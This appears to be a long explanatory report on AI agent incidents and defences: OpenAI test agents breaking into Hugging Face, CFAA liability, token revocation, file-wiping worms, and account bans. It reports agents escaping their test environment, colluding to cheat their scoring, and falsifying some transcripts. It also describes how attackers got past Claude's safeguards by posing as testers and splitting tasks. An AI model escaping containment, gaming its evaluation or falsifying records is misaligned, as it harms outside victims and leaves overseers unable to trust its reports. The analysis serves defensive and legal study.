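The agents attacked Hugging Face through a container, or walled-off computing environment, that they had taken over. A customer of the cloud company Modal was using the container for a public application. Modal said its own platform remained secure. If Hugging Face had struck back at the apparent source, it would have hit Modal's customer. The agents entered four outside accounts during the attack, according to an update to OpenAI (2026), the company's first statement on the incident.

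In a timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face describes recovering some of the agents' logs from the machine they were using to launch the intrusion. It did this during its "counter-intervention" to stop them, and used the logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. Copying the logs without consent from whoever controlled that machine could violate the CFAA.

The security company HiddenLayer also found evidence in two public repositories, where the agents had left files for later collection. It cataloged 544 items and retrieved 510, including tools the agents had used in the break-in.

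Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have a legal duty to notify others before it can know who attacked it. A law firm holding clients' files, for example, might have to describe a breach without knowing whether a criminal, a foreign government or a software test caused it.

### What OpenAI's records added

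Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later asked OpenAI for its records of what the agents did. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* explains that the target of an outside agent sees only what happens on its own systems, while the agent's operator has a fuller record.

OpenAI let two staff members from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining many of its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been working separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their test's automated scoring worked so that they could cheat it, whereas Hugging Face had inferred that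 they wanted to steal the answers. The investigators could read the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not see in its logs.

Even these records were not fully reliable. The agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, on a small scale. An investigator should therefore compare an agent's transcript with records the agent could not change, such as logs from the victim's servers. METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. It estimates that it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Few victims could afford such an inquiry. OpenAI also supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions.

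Some victims learn of an attack only because the agent's operator tells them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that two of the organizations had not noticed.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On the day OpenAI came forward, Delangue said Hugging Face strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement.

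State officials soon began their own inquiries. In August, 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion, including material on the outside accounts its agents had used (MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026)). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)).

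On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta wants court orders to change the company's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The orders will probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, unless the court counts a great many violations.

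OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also cited the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since the attack.

Bonta relies on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which concerns harm to rights that a community shares. He does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). A prosecutor using the CFAA would have to prove more than that the attack was foreseeable.

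### Intent when nobody planned the break-in

Schneier asks why OpenAI does not face charges under the CFAA. The Act's main hacking offenses require a person who intentionally accessed a computer or knowingly sent it harmful code. An agent is not a legal person, so a court would have to consider what the people who built, launched or supervised it knew and intended. No court has yet decided how to do this for an AI system that breaks in without being told to.

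Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, considers how legal responsibility for an agent's attack might depend on the user's instructions. If a user tells an agent to hack a rival, the agent is the user's tool. A vague instruction makes intent harder to prove. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. A court might ask whether the user could have foreseen this, or had deliberately avoided learning how his agent got results. American courts call such avoidance willful blindness and can treat it as knowledge. The case against a company is weakest when its agent does something that nobody there ordered or could reasonably have expected.

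Cohen and colleagues see a possible case against a company that turns off safeguards and runs a capable model with some connection to outside networks. They point to paragraph (a)(5)(B) of the CFAA, which punishes recklessly causing damage. But that paragraph applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization", so a prosecutor who proved that OpenAI ran its test recklessly would still have to connect a person's intent to the entry into Hugging Face.

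Lawyers look to *United States v. Morris* (1991) for guidance. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and made many of them unusable. He argued that he had not intended the damage. The appeals court upheld his conviction because the law at the time required intent only for the unauthorized access, and Morris had written his program to enter computers where he had no account. OpenAI, by contrast, planned a test inside an isolated environment. The ruling shows that a programmer can be guilty of hacking that his program carries out without further direction, but it doesn't settle whether he is guilty if he never meant the program to leave its test environment.

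*Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021) has a similar limit. A car owner complained that a remote software update had damaged his vehicle's system. A federal court in Georgia found that he had adequately alleged the intent the CFAA requires, even though Porsche had not meant to cause the damage. But Porsche had chosen to send the update to its customers' cars, while nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. The court was also ruling at an early stage, only on whether the owner's allegations were sufficient.

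Earlier warnings could strengthen a case against OpenAI. OpenAI's technical report records that on June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an evaluation of the same kind. The on-call staff said there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and added restrictions, then resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI continued despite a known danger. OpenAI could answer that it had investigated and fixed the problems it understood, and that the agents later exploited a different, unknown flaw. This sequence of events is better evidence of carelessness than of a wish to enter someone else's systems.

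Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He thinks the company would have to be at least reckless, which he describes as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. But now that such an incident has happened, he thinks it will be easier to prove that a company could have anticipated one.

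Civil plaintiffs may have an easier time. Alston & Bird notes that in Amazon's suit over Perplexity's shopping agent, the trial court focused on Perplexity continuing after Amazon had told it to stop, and did not ask whether a person had directed each visit. The court granted a preliminary injunction, which is on hold during the appeal. California has also passed a law that generally stops defendants in civil suits from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously.

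In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing the Justice Department to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove.

### Proposals to change the law

Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, argues that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya also sees a possible gap in the Computer Misuse Act, and asks whether it should be a crime to recklessly or negligently release a system that can cause real harm. If it were, prosecutors could focus on the testing and safeguard decisions of the company that released the system, without having to find someone who intended to enter a particular computer.

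Opponents of a new criminal offense can argue that existing civil claims already give companies a financial reason to be careful. A broad criminal law might also discourage companies from looking for incidents or admitting to them. METR acknowledges a similar concern, and says it considered how its own report might affect companies' willingness to invite outside investigators. Two of the organizations that Anthropic's models entered learned of it only because Anthropic checked and told them. A law requiring companies to keep their agents' logs and promptly notify anyone those agents attacked would help victims identify an attacker more than a new offense would, with less need to establish what anyone intended.

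Even that would help only when the operator is a company willing to obey the law. In July, Hugging Face's attacker turned out to be a company that recognized the stolen credentials and called. OpenAI expects such incidents to become more common as models improve, and its technical report warns that attackers may adopt large groups of cooperating agents. A criminal could run such a group with an open model on stolen machines and give it a goal only at the start. Investigators would then have no model provider to ask for logs, and perhaps only one human instruction to find.

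## Revoking a hijacked agent's credentials

Defenders usually start by revoking a hijacked agent's credentials, because they can do this without knowing who the attacker is. But revocation can miss some credentials or take effect too late, and since November 2025 attackers have released malware that can respond to it by destroying the victim's files.

### The credentials an agent holds

No single company can cancel every credential the manufacturer's purchasing agent holds. The email provider, for example, gives it access to the mailbox through OAuth, a standard that lets a person approve a program's access to an account without giving it the password. Other services use API keys, long strings that a program sends with each request and that usually work until someone deletes them.

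| Credential | Who issued it | Who can cancel it | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth tokens for the purchasing mailbox | The email provider, after an employee approved the agent | The employee, the manufacturer's administrator or the provider | An access token, until it expires |
| Token for the supplier database | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Connections the agent has already opened |
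| API key for the ordering system | The company that runs the system | The manufacturer's administrator or that company | Orders the agent has already placed |
| API key for the AI model | The model provider | The manufacturer or the provider | Other keys on the same account |
| Temporary keys for the rented machine | The cloud host | The manufacturer's administrator or the host | Copies an attacker has taken, until they expire or someone blocks them |

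Defenders also have to know that an agent exists. The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) warns that employees' personal agents can enter work applications through OAuth approvals, passwords and API keys without appearing in the consoles companies use to manage agents. If an employee had connected such an agent to the purchasing mailbox, it could still have access after the manufacturer shut down its official agent.

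### How a revocation order travels

When an employee approves the purchasing agent, the email provider's authorization server usually issues an access token and a refresh token. The agent sends the access token, which might last an hour, with every request to the mailbox. The refresh token lasts much longer, and the agent uses it only to get a new access token when the old one expires.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the internet standard for canceling access tokens and refresh tokens. The program that holds a token sends it to the authorization server's revocation address, along with proof of the program's identity. The server checks that it issued the token to that program, then invalidates it. If the provider runs many servers, some may go on accepting the token until the revocation reaches them.

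It matters which token the defender cancels. The standard requires every authorization server to be able to cancel refresh tokens, but only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens. When a server that can do both cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens that came from the same approval. Canceling an access token may leave the refresh token working, in which case an attacker who holds both can get a new access token. The server reports success even for a token that was never valid, so its reply doesn't confirm that the defender submitted the right one.

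An access token can keep working after its refresh token is revoked if the mailbox server doesn't check with the issuer. Some access tokens are self-contained. They list the agent's permissions and an expiry time and carry the issuer's digital signature, so the mailbox server verifies them itself without checking whether they have been revoked. Other access tokens are only reference numbers, which the server has to look up with the issuer on every request. Revoking a reference number takes effect at the next request, but the lookups slow down every legitimate request too. Many services therefore accept self-contained tokens and set them to expire quickly.

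If the manufacturer cancels the refresh token when the agent's self-contained access token has 60 minutes left, an agent making two requests a second can still make 7,200 requests. Five-minute tokens would cut that to at most 600, but even that can be too many. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the Drift victims, found that the thieves copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes with one bulk export.

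To close the gap, the manufacturer can block the agent at the mailbox itself, for example by suspending the account it uses. The issuer can also tell other services about the revocation. In 2013 Lodderstedt and colleagues noted that no standard covered this step. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, has since published one, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, which lets an issuer notify other services that a session has ended. It helps only where both the issuer and the service being notified have adopted it.

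### Tokens passed to other agents

The purchasing agent might hand part of its work to another agent, such as one that compares shipping prices. If it gives that agent a copy of its own token, canceling the token stops both, although the logs may not show which agent made a given request. It is safer to exchange the token for a new one with fewer permissions. But the 2020 OAuth standard for such exchanges treats each one as a one-time event and lets each system decide whether canceling the first token also cancels the second. A hijacked purchasing agent could therefore lose access while the shipping agent continued the attacker's task.

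The manufacturer should cancel the purchasing agent's token first, so that the agent cannot hand out more, and then cancel the tokens the agent has already passed on. It needs a record of every token exchange to find them. If the agent gave one token to each of four other agents, and each of those gave one to each of four more, there are 20 tokens to find besides the agent's own. Some may be on systems that belong to a shipping company, and the manufacturer can only ask that company for help.

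### Who may revoke, and what they owe the people they cut off

The manufacturer may cancel any token for the supplier database because it owns the database, and it may withdraw its approval of the agent's access to the mailbox. The email provider's terms of service commonly allow it to suspend access for security reasons. Each company acts on a service it runs or an account it controls, so the CFAA is rarely an obstacle. CISA 2015 also expressly permits defensive measures on a company's own systems. The revocation standard requires programs to be ready for "unexpected token invalidation at any time".

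The distributor has no such rights over the manufacturer's tokens, even while the manufacturer's agent is attacking it. Some services do accept revocation requests from outsiders. GitHub, for instance, lets anyone who finds exposed GitHub tokens submit them. The risk of abuse is small because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues point out, someone with another person's token could do much more harm by using it than by revoking it.

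The people a company cuts off are often victims themselves, or customers with no connection to the attack. Their contracts usually determine whether they get compensation, and many exclude it for security suspensions. They at least need to know that a theft prompted the cut-off, because they may have other secrets to change. Anthropic did more in 2026, when malware on customers' computers stole their login sessions for Claude. It revoked the sessions, removed saved payment details and refunded the extra charges, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access*. It also warned customers that thieves could steal the next session the same way if the malware was still on their computers (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*). Demand for such credentials is growing. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank,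 Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens to run models on other people's accounts.

### The Drift thefts of August 2025

The thieves who used Drift tokens to copy Salesforce records got the tokens from Salesloft, not from its customers. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, they had access to the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, and used it to download code and add a guest user. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' other services. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft did not explain how they got into the GitHub account.

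Each stolen token gave the thieves whatever access a customer had granted to Drift. At Cloudflare, they first listed the kinds of records available, counted them and checked how much data they could export at once. They then exported the data and deleted the export job from Salesforce's records, so Cloudflare had to reconstruct the theft from other logs. Salesloft later told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known list of internet addresses. If customers had restricted the tokens to those addresses, as Cloudflare now recommends for such connections, the stolen copies would have been much less useful.

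Stopping the thefts took several separate cut-offs over more than two weeks.

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they cut off |
|---|---|---|
| August 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce | Tokens connecting Drift to Salesforce |
| August 28 | Google | Tokens for Drift Email, and the link between Drift and Google's office software |
| August 28 | Salesforce | Drift's connection to Salesforce, then those of all Salesloft products |
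| September 5 | Salesloft | Drift itself |

The first revocation was too narrow. On August 20, Salesloft told customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce that they were not affected. Larsen and colleagues later found that the thieves had also used Drift Email tokens to read a very small number of Google accounts on August 9. Google revoked those tokens 19 days after that access. Sophos (2025), a security company, had not linked Drift directly to Salesforce but still took the safer course and canceled every Drift connection and changed every related secret.

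Salesloft dealt with the OAuth tokens but could not cancel the API keys that some customers had used to connect Drift to other services. Those customers had to delete the keys in each service's own settings, and any who missed the notice could have left a stolen key working.

Google's count of over 700 potentially affected organizations is consistent with the "small number" of customers in Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025), since Salesforce has far more customers than that. The cut-offs also disrupted companies whose data had not been stolen. From August 28 to September 7, Salesloft's main sales software could not exchange data with Salesforce. Calls and emails did not appear in customers' Salesforce records, automatic rules that depended on those records stopped, and sales forecasts were out of date or unavailable. Staff could still phone and email prospects and import contacts from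 spreadsheets. Drift was offline from September 5 to 16, so its chat agent disappeared from customers' websites. Customers had to reconcile two sets of records before the Salesforce connection could resume. Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), a status page, shows the incident as open until October 29.

Salesloft said at the time that it had no evidence of an attack on its main sales software, and Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm it hired, found only limited reconnaissance there. Salesforce's broadest cut-off therefore probably prevented little theft. But Salesforce could not know that on August 28, the day Google reported that the thefts went beyond Salesforce, and ten days of stale records did little harm compared with another round of thefts.

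Notifying victims slowly is harder to defend. Salesloft published a notice when it revoked the tokens on August 20, but Cloudflare saw no reason to connect the revocation with its own systems and didn't learn until August 23 that thieves had taken its data. The stolen support cases contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens, which customers had pasted in while asking for help. Revoking Drift's access didn't revoke those API tokens. Cloudflare found and replaced them in late August and saw no sign of misuse, but for several days the thieves held working tokens whose owners didn't know about the theft.

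### Malware that retaliates against revocation

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, programs that copy themselves from victim to victim. They spread through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. A second version appeared in November 2025. It stole developers' credentials, stored them on GitHub and used the npm tokens among them to infect more code. GitLab (2025), a company that hosts code, discovered that the worm would also destroy a victim's files if it lost access to both GitHub and npm. If its GitHub token failed, it searched GitHub for tokens it had stolen from other victims. If it found none and had no npm token either, it tried to delete the user's files and overwrite them so that nobody could recover them. Kroll's *Shai-Hulud Returns with Mass Credential Theft* reports a similar finding by the security company Aikido.

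GitLab warned that if npm canceled stolen tokens in bulk, or GitHub deleted the worm's stores of data, thousands of infected machines might destroy their users' files at the same time. GitLab inferred this from the worm's code and did not report any actual case. The threat still puts both companies in a difficult position, because revocation could harm the users it is meant to protect.

In 2026 attackers made the trap more sensitive. VentureBeat reported that a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud spread to 172 packages within 48 hours that May. According to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, it checked its stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds for a day and deleted the user's home folder if that one token had stopped working. For some individual developers, the worm also published the token on GitHub with a message warning that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer. A stranger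 who reported the token to help could have destroyed the owner's files. SafeDep's *Inside the Miasma Software Supply Chain Attack Toolkit* found the same feature in a toolkit that can attack several code libraries.

These worms also use AI coding agents to spread. Mini Shai-Hulud added itself to the settings of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that it ran again whenever someone opened the project, even after the developer removed the infected package. In August another worm spread through the packages keyv and cacheable. Marinho (2026) explains in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* that just opening a copy of the infected project could start the worm, including when a security engineer or a coding agent opened it to investigate.

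The August worm also kept checking its stolen token, but when the token failed, it ran whatever command the attacker had supplied. The attacker could change the command at any time, so nobody could predict the damage. Marinho advises disconnecting an infected machine from the network without turning it off, then copying the evidence, removing the malware and only then canceling tokens, starting with npm's to stop the spread. Disconnecting is safe with this worm because it runs the command only when GitHub refuses the token, and a disconnected machine gets no reply.

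Unplugging a machine infected with the November 2025 worm could also be dangerous because, according to GitLab, the worm deletes data when it loses its connections. Freezing the whole machine is safer where the owner or cloud host can do it, since suspended malware can't delete anything.

Waiting is also risky, because the attacker has copies of the tokens and can use them from elsewhere while the defender cleans up. When Infinum, a software company, learned of the May worm, it first told all its engineers not to revoke anything, then scanned every company computer from a central system. It found no infections, so it never had to carry out the rest of its plan, which was to isolate infected machines before changing any credentials.

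### Cutting off at once or watching first

Even without a trap, a defender may want to wait before revoking a credential. Canceling one token alerts the attacker, perhaps before the defender knows what other access he has. For example, canceling every customer's token would not have removed the guest user in Salesloft's GitHub account. Watching can also help the defender identify the attacker. In the purchasing-agent case, the web addresses the agent contacts may be the manufacturer's only lead to the person who hijacked it.

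Cloudflare's timeline shows both the appeal and the danger of watching intruders before revoking their access. The thieves first logged in on August 12 and spent most of the next five days exploring. A defender who noticed them early could have learned that they were interested in support cases and were preparing a large export. But on August 17 they logged in from a new address and started the export 33 seconds later, which would have left a person watching hardly enough time to read the alert and none to consult a lawyer.

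Watching is therefore reasonable only if the defender limits what the attacker can do in the meantime and decides beforehand what will trigger revocation. The manufacturer could block the purchasing agent from placing orders or sending files outside the company, and have its credentials revoked automatically if it tries a bulk export. The attacker may notice that his instructions are failing, but he will have less to gain by hurrying.

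Continuing to watch the agent is hard to justify when it is attacking someone else. Once the distributor complains, the manufacturer knows that its agent is guessing another company's passwords. If the manufacturer lets the agent continue in order to gather evidence, the distributor bears the risk of that investigation, and the decision could support a negligence claim if the agent breaks in.

### False alarms in automatic revocation

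A theft can take just three minutes, which is a reason to let software revoke credentials automatically. The main difficulty is that hijackings are rare, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag agents that haven't been hijacked.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a day and attackers hijack 5 of them. Its detector catches 99 percent of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the others. On an average day it flags about 5 hijacked sessions (5 × 0.99 = 4.95) and about 50 legitimate ones (9,995 × 0.005 ≈ 50), so about one alarm in 11 is real.

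If the company revokes the credentials for every flagged session, it interrupts about ten legitimate jobs for each hijacking it stops. That may be worthwhile for agents that can pay suppliers or read medical records, but probably not for agents that draft meeting notes. The company could have a person check each alarm first, but at ten minutes each, 55 alarms would take about nine hours, and the last hijacked agent in the queue could keep working for most of the day.

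A second automatic check would help. If it confirmed 95 percent of the real hijackings and cleared 95 percent of the false alarms, about 4.7 real alarms and 2.5 false ones would remain. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but an unusual, legitimate job, such as a year-end export of every supplier's records, might trigger false alarms in both.

The company can also make its automatic response easier to undo. Software could immediately stop a flagged agent from making payments or exporting data, and let a person decide whether to revoke its credentials. If the alarm is false, that person can lift the restriction with a click. After a revocation, someone has to approve the agent's access again, as Drift's customers had to do to reconnect Drift to Salesforce.

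A detector's alarms are more reliable when a company knows that a mass theft has taken place. If attackers control 500 of the 10,000 sessions, the same detector flags 495 hijacked sessions and about 48 legitimate ones, so more than nine in ten alarms are real. If thieves may have copied a company's whole store of tokens, as may have happened at Drift, the company doesn't need to work out which sessions look suspicious before canceling them all.

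## Closing attackers' accounts with AI companies and platforms

An attacker may run his own agent, which canceling a hijacked agent's credentials won't stop. If he rents the model behind it, the model provider can close his account, which stops every attack he runs from that account. But he can often return with a new account, a stolen key or another model.

### How a provider finds an attacker

Providers screen requests with classifiers, programs trained to flag likely misuse. Misuse is often hard to recognize from a single request, since a thief and a system administrator might both ask for a script that lists the accounts on a server. Investigators may have to read more of the user's history to learn what the script was for. Some cases start with a tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how information from outside researchers led the company to a Russian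 propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

Investigators then look for related accounts and websites. In another propaganda case, Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites to one account, partly because the operator had registered their addresses within a ten-week period and hosted the sites together. Hackers leave similar links when they reuse servers, standing instructions or lists of stolen passwords.

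After the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, Anthropic closed the attackers' accounts, notified the affected organizations, shared its findings with government agencies and other companies, and added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. The warnings may matter more to victims than the ban, because a banned attacker still has the passwords he stole.

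### Contracts, reasons and appeals

A provider's right to close an account comes mainly from its contract with the customer. Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies forbid breaking into other people's computers, and their terms let them suspend customers who break the rules. American law does not generally require a company to explain why it dropped a customer, though a large business can negotiate for notice and reasons. Both companies let banned users appeal, but each decides the appeals against its own bans.

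The EU's Digital Services Act gives users more protection where it applies. A hosting service that suspends an account for illegal content or a breach of its terms generally has to give specific reasons. All but the smallest online platforms must accept complaints for at least six months and may not leave decisions on them to software alone. Whether selling access to a language model counts as hosting is unsettled.

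Detailed reasons for closing an account can help an attacker, who will rephrase a request if he learns that it led to his detection. A provider can avoid this by telling the customer which rule he broke and when, without describing the detector. An honest customer could then look up what he was doing that day and explain it.

In the purchasing-agent case, the provider could block the one API key that the agent uses instead of closing the manufacturer's whole account. It could also tell the manufacturer about the hidden instructions.

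### The extortion campaign of August 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used the coding agent Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organizations and threaten to publish it. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the victims included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions, and that the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

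Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) calls the method "vibe hacking", meaning that the operator gives an agent general goals and leaves much of the detail to it. The agent looked for ways into networks, collected passwords and helped decide which files to steal. It also studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes.

Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) reports that Anthropic closed the attacker's accounts after he had hit at least 17 organizations, and then built a classifier for this kind of activity and a new detection method. The attacks took place within about a month. The ban ended his use of those accounts, but he had already taken people's records.

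### The espionage campaign of November 2025

The second case involved a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude to target about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack* explains that the attackers got past Claude's safety training by posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. They also divided the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped networks, wrote code to exploit weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

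Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, closing accounts as it found them. Some attackers may therefore have kept their access for days after the discovery.

Several security researchers doubted Anthropic's report of the attack. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticized its lack of indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, which other defenders use to check whether the same attacker has attacked them too. Dan Tentler, who founded the security company Phobos Group, asked why attackers got so much more out of the models than other people did. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery.

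Tentler's doubt is much less convincing now, because Google described a fully automated attack a year later. Beaumont's complaint was sound, because outsiders could not check the story without the records. Anthropic's September 2026 report lists many attackers' addresses and domains, and Microsoft had independently described one of the techniques in July. But outsiders still depend on logs from Anthropic, which sells the model, to judge how much of the work the model did.

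### Attackers who use other people's keys

The 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents monitored whether security products detected its malware and, when they did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Closing the group's accounts would have interrupted this rewriting, but copies already on victims' machines could keep running.

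Closing accounts works less well when attackers use someone else's account. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In a separate break-in, they went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At that speed, a provider that takes a day to notice a stolen key will usually be too late to protect the first victim.

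A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organizations using only stolen keys. He got into at least 14 of his 42 targets. His software rotated through the keys so that his requests blended in with those of their owners. A provider looking at any one of the owners' accounts would have seen a customer with a legitimate history and some odd requests.

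Attackers can also resell stolen keys. When the provider cancels a stolen key, its owner loses service, much as Drift's customers did. An owner who doesn't learn why the key was canceled may leave the new one exposed in the same place. Microsoft has sued people who sold stolen access to its AI services.

### Where banned attackers go

The simplest way for a banned attacker to return is to open a new account. Anthropic found propagandists using foreign phone numbers, rotating accounts and services that mask internet addresses to hide. A Russian-speaking criminal group used bots to sign up for accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, solve the tests meant to exclude bots and get through identity checks. Stricter checks would make replacement accounts more expensive, but would also burden honest customers and encourage attackers to steal accounts instead.

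A ban at one provider also doesn't apply at the others. The same criminal group planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then gave the group working keys for several providers' models, so losing one provider's service would have been only an inconvenience. The group then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Providers can warn each other about an attacker's addresses and methods.

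A banned attacker can also download an open model and run it himself. He needs suitable machines and may have to accept a weaker model, but no provider can cut him off. Bans could therefore push the most careful attackers to open models, where defenders see the least of their activity.

Even so, criminals go to considerable trouble to steal keys when they could download a model for free, which suggests that they value access to the leading models. The group that attacked the 30 AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and all failed. Losing access slows such people down and may make their work worse, though nobody has measured by how much.

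### Security testers who look like attackers

Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Testers ask models for many of the same things as criminals, but they have the system owner's permission, which the model provider usually can't see.

The espionage group exploited this by claiming to be testers. Other attackers in the 2026 report used PentAGI, a freely available set of agents for penetration testing, and one group kept a separate file defining the scope of work for each target, as a professional tester might. A provider that banned everyone who worked this way would shut out defenders as well as attackers. Hugging Face experienced a milder version of this mistake when blocked requests forced it to change models while investigating a break-in.

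A record of genuine security work doesn't prove that a user is honest. Anthropic reports that one attacker claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. A Chinese-speaking espionage team tested security products in its laboratory while trying to break into foreign governments' systems. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one had been an intern at a security company.

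Providers can check testers' identities in advance and give approved ones broader access. These trusted access programs reduce mistaken bans, but they give criminals a reason to steal an approved tester's account, and Anthropic has seen attackers try to reach restricted models through the programs. The best evidence in an appeal is the client's permission, including the systems and dates it covers. The provider can confirm this with the client directly. A tester in the middle of a job needs an answer within hours, so a slow review may do real harm even if the provider eventually restores the account.

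### The *Amazon v. Perplexity* injunction

A website may also want to exclude an agent that uses a genuine customer's account. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is about shopping, not theft, but it tests the legal force of a website's refusal to admit such an agent.

Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon for a logged-in user. The assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, according to the court opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products would not be allowed to use the store. Perplexity declined to add a label to the assistant's requests that would have let Amazon recognize and block it, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. Amazon tried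 technical blocks, sent a cease-and-desist demand, and in November 2025 sued under the CFAA and a similar California law.

The demand letter mattered because of *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place, and it accessed Facebook with the permission of those users. Facebook sent it a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its internet addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that after the letter Power needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. The court gave the letter more weight than the blocks because a person who meets a technical block may not know that the owner has barred them specifically.

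On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until a court decides the case. She found Amazon likely to win because Amazon had not authorized Perplexity's access, regardless of what Amazon's customers had allowed, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

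### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

At the argument on June 11, the judges resisted Perplexity's comparison of its assistant to the search function in an ordinary browser, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity’s Bid for AI Bot Access to Amazon Raises Eyebrows* (2026). But one of them also worried about the "unintended consequences" of upholding the injunction, according to Law360's *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*.

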